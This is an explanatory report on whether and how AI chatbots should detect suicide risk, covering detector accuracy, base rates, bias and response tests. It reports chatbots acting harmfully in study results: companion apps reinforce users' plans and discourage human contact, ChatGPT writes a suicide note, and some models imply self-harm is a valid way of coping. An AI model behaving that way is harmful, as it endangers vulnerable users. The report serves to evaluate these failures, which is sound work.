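If a company chooses not to monitor conversations, someone it could have helped may die. One reader replied to Techdirt's article, "You can have more privacy, at the cost of less interventions", and asked supporters to admit the trade-off. Christakis does acknowledge that a provider can't step in to prevent harm if it can't see the conversation.

Bereaved families have pressed for more scanning. The Star's *Meta's 'bonfire' of safety policies a danger to teens, charity says* (2025) reports that the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity named after Molly Russell, who died at 14, wants the law to require platforms to search proactively for content about intense depression, suicide and self-harm. The charity's main concern is what social media shows to children. Searching for harmful posts to take down is less intrusive than searching a child's private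 messages for signs of danger, but the charity's basic point, that companies won't find these things unless they look, applies to both.

Privacy may also make it easier for users to avoid other people. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Rottenberg's log, told Psychiatric Times (2025) that the brain can learn to find relief in suicidal thinking, that this relief reinforces the thinking, and that the same loop can occur with chatbots. The interview recommends that chatbots direct people more firmly toward human connection as their distress rises. A chatbot can do that without telling anyone, so Whiteside's concern supports changing the replies more than it supports sending alerts.

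OpenAI's systems flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations several times in June 2025, months before the attack killed eight people, and the company banned the account without contacting the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. Scanning more conversations wouldn't have corrected that decision, because OpenAI had already found the shooter's. Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, told The Logic that after such events "safety is ratcheted up" at the expense of privacy.

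The case for watching less is strongest against long storage, reuse and routine human reading, and weakest against a brief automated check whose result only the user learns. A company can show a user a helpline number and then discard the check's risk score. To alert a user's relative, it has to know who that relative is, and to have a person review the alert first, it has to let a stranger read what the user wrote. Whether such alerts are worth this loss of privacy depends partly on how many of the people flagged are in danger, and on whether knowing that someone may be watching leads others to stop writing to the chatbot.

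## How accurately software can tell who is in danger

Finding people at risk can mean recognizing that someone has expressed suicidal thoughts or predicting who will attempt suicide. If a woman writes that she thinks about dying most nights, but she never goes on to attempt suicide, flagging her is correct for the first task and a false positive for the second.

Software can recognize suicidal thoughts fairly well because the evidence is in the text. Predicting suicide is much harder, and software does it poorly, because much of what decides whether somebody acts, such as an argument, hasn't happened yet. Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when very few of the hundreds of millions of people it screens are at risk.

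### Keyword lists, embeddings and language-model judges

The simplest detector is a keyword list, which flags any message containing a listed word or phrase. A list is fast and cheap, can run on a phone, and lets anyone see why it flagged a message. But it misses people in danger whose words aren't on the list, and it flags people who are only exaggerating. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "missed the bus kms", where "kms" is short for "kill myself".

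An embedding classifier first turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then learns from labeled examples how much weight to give each number. In a simple version, a message with embedding x gets the score

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where w holds the learned weights and b is a constant. The score lies between 0 and 1. "I can't see a reason to wake up tomorrow" can score highly without containing any obvious keyword, because it resembles examples that people labeled as suicidal. The drawback is that nobody can easily tell why a particular message got its score.

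A language-model judge is a large language model that reads the conversation and written instructions, then returns a decision. In *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026), the judge had to choose one of six kinds of crisis, or "no crisis", and briefly explain its choice. The researchers compared three models with four human experts on 206 messages and used the model that agreed most with the experts. A judge can use the conversation to assess whether "I can't do this anymore" is about a job or about being alive, but it is slower and more expensive to run on every message.

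Companies therefore often combine these methods. Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, uses an embedding model to catch as many worrying messages as possible and then a language model to remove false alarms. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes Sword Health's system, which has a similar second step to filter out metaphors, exaggeration and past events.

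There is some evidence from a related task that a two-stage system can make flags more accurate. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looked for warning signs in chatbot conversations, such as a chatbot claiming to have a body. About 66% of a simple classifier's flags were correct, compared with 88% for a language-model judge and 97% for a two-stage system. But the study couldn't measure how many cases each method missed, and a second step that only removes flags can't recover anyone the first step overlooked.

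A language model isn't always better than a keyword list at detecting suicide-related text. Bloom and colleagues tested both on 171,468 pieces of text that American teenagers at elevated risk had typed on their phones. Human raters marked 749, or 0.44%, as related to suicide. A keyword list adapted to teenagers' language and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini each caught 86% of these, but 57% of the list's flags were correct, compared with only 36% of the model's. GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and the researchers gave it only a few examples to learn from, so a current model would probably do better.

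All of these detectors need a rule for how much evidence justifies a flag. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) shows the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms in an audit of Ash. A language-model judge read each session four times. In September 2025, clinicians reviewed 276 sessions that the judge had flagged at least once and Ash's own classifier had not flagged. They confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 45, or 16%. This was more work than the clinicians could sustain, so for December the researchers required flags in at least three of the four readings. The clinicians then reviewed 68 sessions and confirmed 35, or 51%.

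The stricter rule seems to have missed few mistakes. In September, 318 sessions received only one or two flags, and the researchers found none in which a person at risk had gone without crisis resources. A different chatbot might make mistakes that only the looser rule would catch.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector's sensitivity and specificity don't tell a worried brother how likely it is that an alert about his sister is correct. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are true cases. Bayes' rule shows how it depends on the base rate:

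positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

The fraction is the share of all users whom the detector flags correctly, divided by the share it flags, correctly or not.

If OpenAI's 2025 estimate is exactly right, 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, are at risk and 798.8 million are not. The table shows what would happen at three assumed levels of specificity if a detector caught 90% of those at risk, or 1.08 million people, and a reviewer needed five minutes for each flag.

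| Assumed specificity | False flags a week | All flags a week | Share of flags that are correct | Reviewer hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8.0 million | 9.1 million | 12% | 756,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.8 million | 1.9 million | 57% | 157,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.08 million | 1.2 million | 93% | 97,000 |

A detector that catches 90% of users at risk and wrongly flags only 1% of safe users is still wrong in about seven of every eight flags, because safe users far outnumber those at risk. For every 10 users at risk there are about 6,660 safe users, so the detector produces about 9 correct flags and 67 false alarms.

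Spending five minutes reviewing each flag would take nearly 19,000 people working 40 hours a week at 99% specificity, or about 3,900 at 99.9%. Five minutes may be too short for a conversation that has lasted all evening. Many of the reviewers would have to work at night, since Bloom and colleagues found that the share of teenagers' typing related to suicide was highest between midnight and 6 a.m. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, which would raise the counts by at least a quarter but leave the percentages unchanged.

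Even if the detector caught all 1.2 million people at risk, the share of correct flags at 99% specificity would rise only from 12% to 13%. Screening a group at higher risk would help much more. If 1.5% of the group were at risk instead of 0.15%, about 58% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Optional features like Trusted Contact could have this advantage if the people who sign up are at higher risk than other users.

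The table counts each person once, but many detectors score each message separately, so errors accumulate. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and that its errors are independent. The chance that somebody who sends 100 harmless messages gets at least one false flag is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If every safe user sent 100 messages a week, a detector with a specificity of 99.9% per message would have a specificity of only about 90.5% per person, and it would wrongly flag 76 million safe users. Even if it still found 90% of the users at risk, only 1.4% of the people it flagged would be at risk. To keep the error rate at 0.1% per person, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 100,000.

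A detector's errors aren't independent from one message to the next. It may wrongly flag a novelist every day but never a man who only asks about recipes. False flags therefore fall on fewer people than they would if errors were independent, which is better for most users but worse for the novelist. Repeated messages also give the detector more chances to detect somebody who really is at risk. Companies should therefore measure errors per person or per conversation as well as per message.

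### Why good test scores may not last

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), Nelson, Wong and colleagues tested three detectors on 1,800 messages, half of which described some kind of mental health crisis. Language models wrote the messages, and two clinicians labeled them. Most of the researchers work for Verily, the health technology company that made one of the detectors.

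Verily's detector had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. A moderation model from OpenAI scored 41.9% and 99.9%, and one from NVIDIA scored 75.9% and 75.6%. The researchers calculated that if 2% of messages showed a crisis, 72% of Verily's flags would be correct, compared with 90% of OpenAI's and 6% of NVIDIA's. OpenAI's model missed more than half of the crises, but its flags were the most reliable. The test was a little unfair to OpenAI's model because the crises included abuse and neglect as well as suicide, and the model wasn't built to cover all of them.

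At a base rate of 0.15%, the share of correct flags would fall to about 16% for Verily and 39% for OpenAI. These figures may be too optimistic, because the harmless messages were about topics such as appointments and insurance, which are easy to tell apart from a crisis. On a second set of 794 messages related to mental health, specificity fell to 85.9% for Verily and 89.9% for OpenAI. Most ChatGPT conversations are not about mental health, so performance on ChatGPT could lie between the two results.

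The test was also too small to show what share of the model's flags would be correct in practice. OpenAI's model made one error on 900 harmless messages, and the 95% confidence interval for its specificity ran from 99.4% to 100%. At a base rate of 0.15%, this means that anywhere from about one in ten flags to nearly all of them could be correct. A detector would have to classify about 3,000 harmless messages without an error before a company could be 95% confident that the detector's specificity was at least 99.9%.

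Experts don't always agree on when a conversation shows risk. Five psychologists labeled 662 simulated conversations for Areias and colleagues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for individual turns. When they disagreed about where the risk first appeared, their answers were about two turns apart on average. Sword Health's system flagged 92% of the conversations that showed a risk of harm to the user or someone else, and correctly did not flag 85% of the safe ones.

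These tests may also understate how often products miss people in danger. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's health product in which crisis alerts appeared inconsistently, even when the test cases included a specific plan for self-harm.

### An audit of real conversations

The Ash audit is more informative because it used real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues, four of whom work for Slingshot AI, took 20,000 random sessions from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Ash uses a classifier to show a crisis banner, and the chatbot can also offer crisis resources in its reply. The researchers later used a separate language model as a judge to look for mistakes.

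To check the judge, clinicians read 600 random sessions without knowing its verdicts. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, a base rate of 1%. The judge had flagged all six and five others, so 54.5% of its flags were correct (its positive predictive value). Its specificity was 99.2%. If the base rate had been 0.15%, only about 15% of its flags would have been correct.

The judge's sensitivity of 100% is based on only six cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from 54.1% to 100%, so the judge might miss almost half of the people at risk. The positive predictive value is based on only 11 flags, and an interval calculated the same way runs from about 23% to 83%.

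Ash's own classifier did worse than the judge. It missed 80 sessions in which clinicians confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If the 1% base rate applied to all 20,000 sessions, there would have been about 200 such sessions, and the classifier would have missed 40% of them. This estimate is very rough because it also depends on those six cases.

The chatbot itself gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 sessions. The other three involved self-harm. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous abbreviation at the end of the session, and in another the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but didn't mention a hotline. Having two safeguards that work in different ways helped a great deal, because some users referred to suicide only indirectly and the chatbot could sometimes detect from context what the classifier had missed.

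The clinicians found no one in the 600 random sessions who had needed crisis resources and not received them. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5%, or 100 of the 20,000 sessions. People who agree to share their conversations may also speak more openly than those who don't, which would make it easier to detect when they are in danger.

### Predicting who will act

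*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies of algorithms designed to predict suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment. Most of the algorithms used health records, insurance claims or national registers. Average sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82%, depending on the outcome and the type of study, and specificity from 91% to 95%.

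The 82% figure came from case-control studies, which tend to exaggerate accuracy. These studies compare people who harmed themselves with a selected group who did not. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the algorithms missed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

The review also shows that the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a flag is ten times as common among people who later harm or kill themselves as among those who don't, which is slightly better than the average algorithm managed. In the general population, where the researchers put the risk of suicide at 0.01% a year, only 0.1% of flags would be correct. Among people who have just left hospital after treatment for self-harm, 2% die by suicide within a year, and 17%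 of flags would be correct. If the flag were predicting repeated self-harm in the same group, where the base rate is 16%, 66% of flags would be correct.

A chatbot company would have an even harder task, because it mostly needs to know who is in danger in the next few hours or days. About 6.5% of people harm themselves in the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. If an algorithm were twice as good as the one above, 58% of its flags would be correct over the year, but only 30% over the first four weeks. Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate for screening people or for deciding who gets treatment.

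Reported results are better for adolescents. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) pooled 42 studies in *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* and found a sensitivity of 80% for suicide attempts, meaning the models flagged 80% of the adolescents who attempted suicide. The average AUC was 0.84, so a model would score a randomly chosen adolescent who attempted suicide above one who didn't 84% of the time. But AUC doesn't account for how rare attempts are, so a model can have a high AUC even if most of its flags are wrong. Only five of the 42 studies tested a model on data from outside the original sample.

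These findings don't refute the claim that software can recognize suicidal thoughts. Spittal and colleagues excluded studies that measured only suicidal ideation, and the algorithms they reviewed mostly used patients' records. If someone writes "I want to die tonight", a detector should flag the message because she needs a good reply now, whether or not she later dies by suicide. But it would be a mistake to treat the flag as a prediction that she will.

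*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal ideation and whether they later died by suicide. About 60% of those who died had not expressed it at the earlier assessment. Of those who had expressed it, 1.7% died by suicide over an average of nine years, and outside psychiatric settings only 0.3% did.

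Even a perfect detector of expressed suicidal thoughts would miss many of the people who go on to die, and nearly everyone it flagged would survive. Some may survive because somebody helped, so their survival doesn't mean that a response was unnecessary. In the four studies that recorded suicide plans, people with a plan had about 8.5 times the odds of later suicide, compared with 3.2 times for people with suicidal thoughts in studies that did not specify how serious the thoughts were. This suggests that a company should take a specific plan more seriously than a general wish to die.

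### Whom the software misreads

Most of this research used English. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) covers six other languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Thai. It cites earlier findings that models perform worse outside English and notes that there is little research on mental health text originally written in other languages.

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) found that some small language models labeled every call as at risk, so they did not separate callers in danger from the rest. They caught 100% of the callers at risk, but only 34% of their flags were correct. Translating the calls into English sometimes preserved performance and could be a fairly inexpensive fix.

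Translation can introduce errors. *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) compared urgency ratings for 100 emergency scenarios translated into 29 languages. People's ratings were consistent across languages, but language models' ratings of the same scenario sometimes ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". The scenarios covered emergencies in general rather than suicide, but a company that uses one threshold worldwide may still be applying very different standards in different countries.

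Worse performance may also mean more missed cases. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well two models detect stigmatizing remarks about mental illness. Both were less accurate with Chinese prompts than with English ones, but the share of their flags that were correct hardly changed. If suicide detection behaves the same way, fewer of the Chinese-speaking users who need a banner would get one, though they wouldn't see more unnecessary banners.

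There is less evidence on dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) examined emotion detection in 2.7 million tweets from Los Angeles. The models predicted more anger and less joy in neighborhoods with more African American residents. A detector with this bias might miss despair by mistaking it for anger, but the study didn't test that.

Models that predict suicide attempts from health records provide more evidence on race. Some models in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* identified none of the Black patients who attempted suicide, but one comparison included only one such patient and another only twelve, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. In *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024), which covered 16,835 patients, one existing model performed well, with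 an AUC of 0.81, and another much less well, with 0.68. Unequal accuracy is therefore not inevitable, but a company can only find out whether its detector works equally well for each group by testing it on each one.

Age affects a detector's errors partly because suicide risk differs between age groups. Bloom and colleagues also tested their keyword list on a lower-risk group aged 8 to 16, in which only 0.06% of entries were related to suicide. The list performed worse in this group, mostly because a larger share of its flags were false. Even a detector that works equally well on children's and adults' writing will produce more false alarms for each correct flag in whichever group is at lower risk. The list also flagged girls, White teenagers and sexual or gender minorities more often than others, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected bias or real differences in what these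 groups wrote.

Jokes are a common source of false alarms. Staff read all 8,247 entries that the list had flagged in one group of teenagers and found that only 53% were about suicide. Of those, about 20% were jokes or exaggeration, and only 14.5% were serious statements about the writer's own current, active suicidal thoughts or behavior. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to identify the serious statements, it found 65% of them, and 34% of the entries it selected were correct. Teenagers with a history of suicidal thoughts or behavior joked about suicide about as often as those without one. This suggests that a joke alone is weak evidence of danger, though for some people it may be a first attempt to tell somebody.

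Fiction and quotations cause similar problems. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) labels real chat logs and counts only explicit statements about the user's own present or future intent. It excludes song lyrics, metaphors, past intent, and documents the user wrote to someone else. This rule would avoid flagging most novelists, but it would also exclude a suicide note addressed to the writer's parents. Sophie Rottenberg asked ChatGPT for help with a suicide note, and a detector that followed this rule would need to pick up the danger from the rest of her conversation.

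Researchers are starting to build tests for these distinctions. *CRADLE Bench* (2025) evaluates 15 models on social media posts. Mental health professionals labelled the posts to separate passive wishes to die from active suicidal thoughts and to show when they occurred. Similar tests for fiction, dialects and more languages would be valuable, because a detector's average accuracy can be high even if it hardly works for some groups.

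### What each error rate can justify

A helpline notice is reasonable even if only 12% of flags are correct, because an unneeded notice does so little harm. Even the 1.4% from the example of accumulating errors could be acceptable for a single notice, but showing unneeded notices to 76 million people every week would make users more likely to ignore them.

A company can refuse all requests for self-harm instructions without knowing which users are in danger. Locking users out of the conversation because of a risk score would be much harder to defend, since at 99% specificity about seven in eight of the users locked out would not be at risk.

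Human review requires a more accurate detector than showing a notice does. At 99% specificity, strangers would read private conversations from about eight million users a week who are not in danger. At 99.9%, the number would fall to 800,000, still a lot, but easier to justify if the reviews lead to help that people have asked for. Reviewing only users who have signed up for alerts would reduce the number much further.

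An alert to a friend or parent shouldn't rely on the classifier alone. Suppose that human reviewers approve 90% of the correct flags and reject 95% of the false ones. With a detector at 99% specificity, about 71% of the resulting alerts would be correct, and with one at 99.9%, about 96% would be. But the reviewers would also reject some correct flags, so the share of at-risk people who trigger an alert would fall from 90% to 81%. Real reviewers may do worse than these assumed figures, because an ambiguous conversation can be as hard for a person to judge as for a model. Meta's policy of alerting parents when a teenager's intent remains ambiguous gives up some of the improvement in accuracy.

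Sending the police requires evidence of immediate danger, and the error rates in this research are too high to justify sending them on the basis of a score. Even when software correctly flags suicidal thoughts, the flag is weak evidence of whether the person will act tonight. If a company contacts emergency services at all, it should do so because of something specific the person has written, such as a plan to act now, and only after a trained reviewer has read it in context.

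The poor record of prediction is also a reason not to keep risk scores for years, because a score from one bad week is very weak evidence of what somebody will do much later. A low score also doesn't show that a person is safe. Chatbots should therefore make helpline details easy for everyone to find, including people their software has never flagged.

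## How well chatbots respond once they notice

A chatbot can recognize that someone is thinking about suicide and still reply badly. The best general assistants now give a safe reply to a single alarming message almost every time. They do worse in long conversations, and companion chatbots do even worse.

Results for the same model can differ widely between tests. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Fable 5.1, reported in its *System Card* (2026), the model replied harmlessly to 99.3% of single messages that might pose a risk, but behaved appropriately in only 60% of long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. That second figure rose to 94% on Claude.ai, where the model also receives Anthropic's system prompt.

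### How the tests work

The simplest test gives the chatbot one message with no earlier conversation. Some messages are clearly dangerous, such as a request for self-harm instructions from somebody in crisis. Others are harmless, such as a question about suicide prevention research, or ambiguous, such as a scene from a story. The harmless messages matter because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of the harmless messages, or about one in 1,300.

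In a long-conversation test, another model usually plays the user. Anthropic's policy experts describe a person, what they want and how they will try to get it. Claude Opus 4.6 then writes that person's messages, reacting to each reply. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. The model can fail by refusing too much, pushing resources too hard or giving away too much.

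Another kind of test has a new model continue real conversations from the middle. Anthropic uses conversations about suicide or self-harm that users shared anonymously through its feedback button. The earlier replies came from older Claude models, which sometimes handled the conversation badly. The new model treats those replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes it harder to correct course. The test therefore measures how well a model recovers, and can't show how often its own conversations go wrong.

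Clinicians are too slow to score thousands of conversations, so most large tests use a language model to judge the chatbot's replies. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked whether such a judge agrees with clinicians. They validated a test called VERA-MH, using 90 simulated conversations between ten invented users and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The invented users' suicide risk ranged from none to immediate, and some users were much more open about it than others.

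Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, stayed supportive and was clear about the limits of AI. They based each rating on the worst thing the chatbot did on that point. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the model judge's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. A majority of three is less erratic than any one of its members and therefore easier to agree with, so the higher figure doesn't make the model a better judge than a clinician.

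The result is still reassuring about the scoring, but less so about the conversations, because the clinicians gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were. A judge could agree perfectly with clinicians about how to score an unrealistic conversation. All the raters and researchers worked for Spring Health, a mental health company, so a replication by outsiders would be useful.

### What the makers report

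The table gives Anthropic's results for four models from 2026. The first two columns of results are for each model without a system prompt, as other companies receive it when they build products on Claude.

| Model | Harmless replies to single risky messages | Appropriate long conversations | Appropriate long conversations on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.3% | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
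| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.3% | 58% (± 14) | 100% |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the models. Fable 5.1's true score without a system prompt could be from 46% to 74%, a range that includes all the other scores in that column. Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes its mental health results as comparable to those of Opus 5.

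The effect of the system prompt is much clearer. It raises Fable 5.1's score by 34 percentage points, with only a slight increase in unnecessary refusals. On Claude.ai, the model refused 0.45% of harmless single messages about suicide and self-harm, compared with none in the test without the prompt. Anthropic can also change the prompt without retraining the model. When Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some discussions of suicide worse than earlier models, Anthropic largely dealt with the problem by updating the prompt.

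Much of the safety comes from a prompt that other companies don't have to use. A start-up that builds a friendly chatbot on Claude with a prompt only about tone might get results closer to 60% than to 94%, although Anthropic's other safeguards would probably prevent some of the failures. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable protections where users may be in distress.

Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations and found that the new model asked users directly about suicidal thoughts more often than its predecessor did. It also didn't promise that a crisis line would never contact emergency services, which is important because some do. But it sometimes implied that self-harm is a valid way of coping, by acknowledging that it can bring relief. It also sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services.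 Anthropic partly fixed these problems by changing the system prompt before the launch.

People's fears about helplines are hard for a chatbot to respond to because some of them are reasonable. If someone has had a bad call, the chatbot will lose their trust by insisting that helplines are wonderful, but it may put them off calling again if it agrees with them too strongly.

Anthropic published results on all three kinds of test for Claude Opus 4.5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.1, again without a system prompt. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk, in 86% of long conversations, and in 91% of cases where it took over a real chat. Opus 4.1 scored 97.2%, 56% and 36%. The two models differed by 1.4 percentage points on the single-message test and by 55 points on the takeover test. Publishing only the single-message scores would have hidden nearly all of this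 improvement, and could also hide a decline.

Every score without a system prompt in the table is well below the 86% that Opus 4.5 scored earlier in long conversations. Anthropic updates its tests from time to time, so scores from different years aren't strictly comparable. But Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had got worse in this area, so part of the drop may be real.

In October 2025, OpenAI found that an updated GPT-5 followed the company's desired behavior in 91% of a set of hard suicide and self-harm cases, compared with 77% for the version it replaced. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the failure rate should be lower in ordinary use, but the company also decided what counted as desired behavior.

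Other OpenAI scores suggest the improvement was less even. An addendum to the company's GPT-5 report describes a stricter and narrower measure, in which a model checks only whether a reply contains something OpenAI's policies forbid. According to figures published with GPT-5.1, the October update raised the share of acceptable replies to requests for self-harm instructions from 85.8% to 94.3%, but the share for messages expressing an intent to self-harm stayed at 89.3%. A reply can avoid everything forbidden and still be cold or unhelpful, so the update may have made replies to these messages kinder without making forbidden ones rarer.

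OpenAI reports that its 2026 model, GPT-6 Astra, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests, including severe cases in which the danger is apparent only from the wider context. These are the right kind of cases to test, but the comparison covers harmful requests in general, so it is only indirect evidence about how the model handles conversations about suicide.

### Why long conversations go worse

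Part of the explanation is that small risks add up over many replies, as in the argument for stopping a conversation. If each reply is acceptable with probability 0.993, roughly Fable 5.1's single-message score, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 replies in a conversation are acceptable is

0.993²⁰ ≈ 87%.

This chance would fall to 60% only after about 73 replies. So unless Anthropic's test conversations were very long, the low score must have another cause. The long test is harder to pass because it measures whether the whole conversation was appropriate, while the single-message test measures only whether a reply is harmless. The replies may also get worse as the conversation goes on.

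A long, friendly conversation may make a chatbot less likely to respond well to a worrying remark, because a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. After fifty friendly exchanges, most of that text is the chatbot agreeing with the user, and the system prompt and one worrying remark are a small part of it. The easiest next reply is another in the same style. The same tendency towards consistency makes it hard for a model to take over a chat that has gone wrong.

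Danger can also build up gradually. A user may mention a breakup, then mention a bottle of wine, then ask about medication, and none of these messages would be alarming alone. Anthropic's reviewers saw two failures of this sort in Fable 5.1 across several sensitive subjects. It sometimes helped before establishing why the user was asking, and it sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Similarly, ChatGPT refused to write a suicide note for Sophie Rottenberg but later wrote one.

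Tests probably understate the problem because their conversations are short. Bentley and colleagues stopped theirs at 20 turns or 4,000 words. Another group tried conversations of up to 30 turns but settled on 20, because most had stopped developing after about 15. Simulated users soon run out of new things to say, which may not be true of a lonely person. Adam Raine and Rottenberg both wrote much more than that to ChatGPT. Longer tests would be expensive, but companies could build them from chats that users have agreed to share.

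### General assistants and companions

Independent tests show large differences between chatbots. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues had five models answer each of 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets three times. A model judge scored the more than 30,000 replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 very rarely gave harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast did so much more often. GPT-5 nano was the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, and anyone can download DeepSeek's model, so small or openly available models are not necessarily unsafe. The researchers attribute the differences mainly to how carefully each company trained its model for safety. All five models responded poorly to indirect signs of danger and tended to give formulaic replies.

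The models received those messages without a system prompt or any earlier conversation, so the study tested models rather than the products people use. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested products through their public interfaces. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. They created six fictional users, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow, and wrote two versions of each, one with suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. Each version had ten 20-turn conversations with each of eight chatbots, for 960 conversations in all.

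A model judge looked for nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as discouraging human contact, validating harmful beliefs or moving the user closer to acting. The table gives the share of conversations in which it found at least five instances.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% |
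| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps were much more harmful than most of the general assistants, but Grok, a general assistant, was also unsafe. The character presented as a therapist did no better than the one presented as a bully. This is worrying because someone in distress is more likely to choose the therapist and to believe it.

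Noticing the danger didn't guarantee a good response. The judge rated Grok as recognizing the risk in 85% of conversations, but Grok behaved harmfully at least five times in nearly the same share. Among the general assistants, recognition was only weakly associated with safer behavior (a correlation of −0.165). The companion apps often listened without judging, but they made crisis referrals at a rate of only 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. The research that Nix reported in *TIME* in October 2026 found a similar weakness.

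In an earlier study, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster and colleagues (2025) presented chatbots with emergencies described by simulated teenagers. General assistants gave referrals in 73.3% of cases, and companions in 11.1%. The emergencies weren't all about suicide, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those of Liao and colleagues, but in both studies companions referred people to help far less often than general assistants did.

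The differences between chatbots grew when the simulated users had a plan. GPT-5.5 became safer, as the share of its conversations with five or more harmful instances fell from 23.3% to 10.0%. Grok's share rose from 65% to 100%. Replika's average rose from 6 to 18 harmful instances per conversation. In one conversation, a companion app missed the crisis, reinforced the user's readiness to act and gave no referral. GPT-5.5's improvement is encouraging because it suggests a chatbot can become more careful as the danger grows. However, some of the change may come from the scoring, because the judge may also have reacted to the more explicit language.

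The study has other weaknesses. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which may have favored replies that resembled its own. Six experts reviewed the definitions in the scoring guide but did not check the judge's scores for individual conversations the way the clinicians did for VERA-MH. The simulated users mixed Singapore's languages and sometimes wrote in Singlish, the local variety of English, which may have confused some chatbots more than others.

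Claude Sonnet 5's results differ widely between two tests, so no single percentage should be given too much weight. Anthropic found that it behaved appropriately in 90% of long conversations on Claude.ai. Liao and colleagues also tested the public version and found at least one harmful behavior in 46.7% of conversations. They regard most of these as isolated misjudgments, and many may have passed under Anthropic's guide. Comparisons between chatbots within one test are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute scores. A bias towards OpenAI's style could shift GPT-5.5 by a place or two in the ranking, but it is unlikely to explain why the companion apps did so badly.

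This evidence favors letting the better general assistants keep talking rather than stop in a fairly short conversation, but it gives little support for letting a companion app keep talking to a user who has a plan.

### What happens to the user afterwards

None of these tests measures whether the person was safer afterwards. Simulated users can't be followed up, the people who wrote the messages in old datasets are mostly impossible to trace, and the real chats that Anthropic uses are anonymous. The audit of Ash used real sessions but judged only what the chatbot wrote. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues note that studies following people over time are still lacking.

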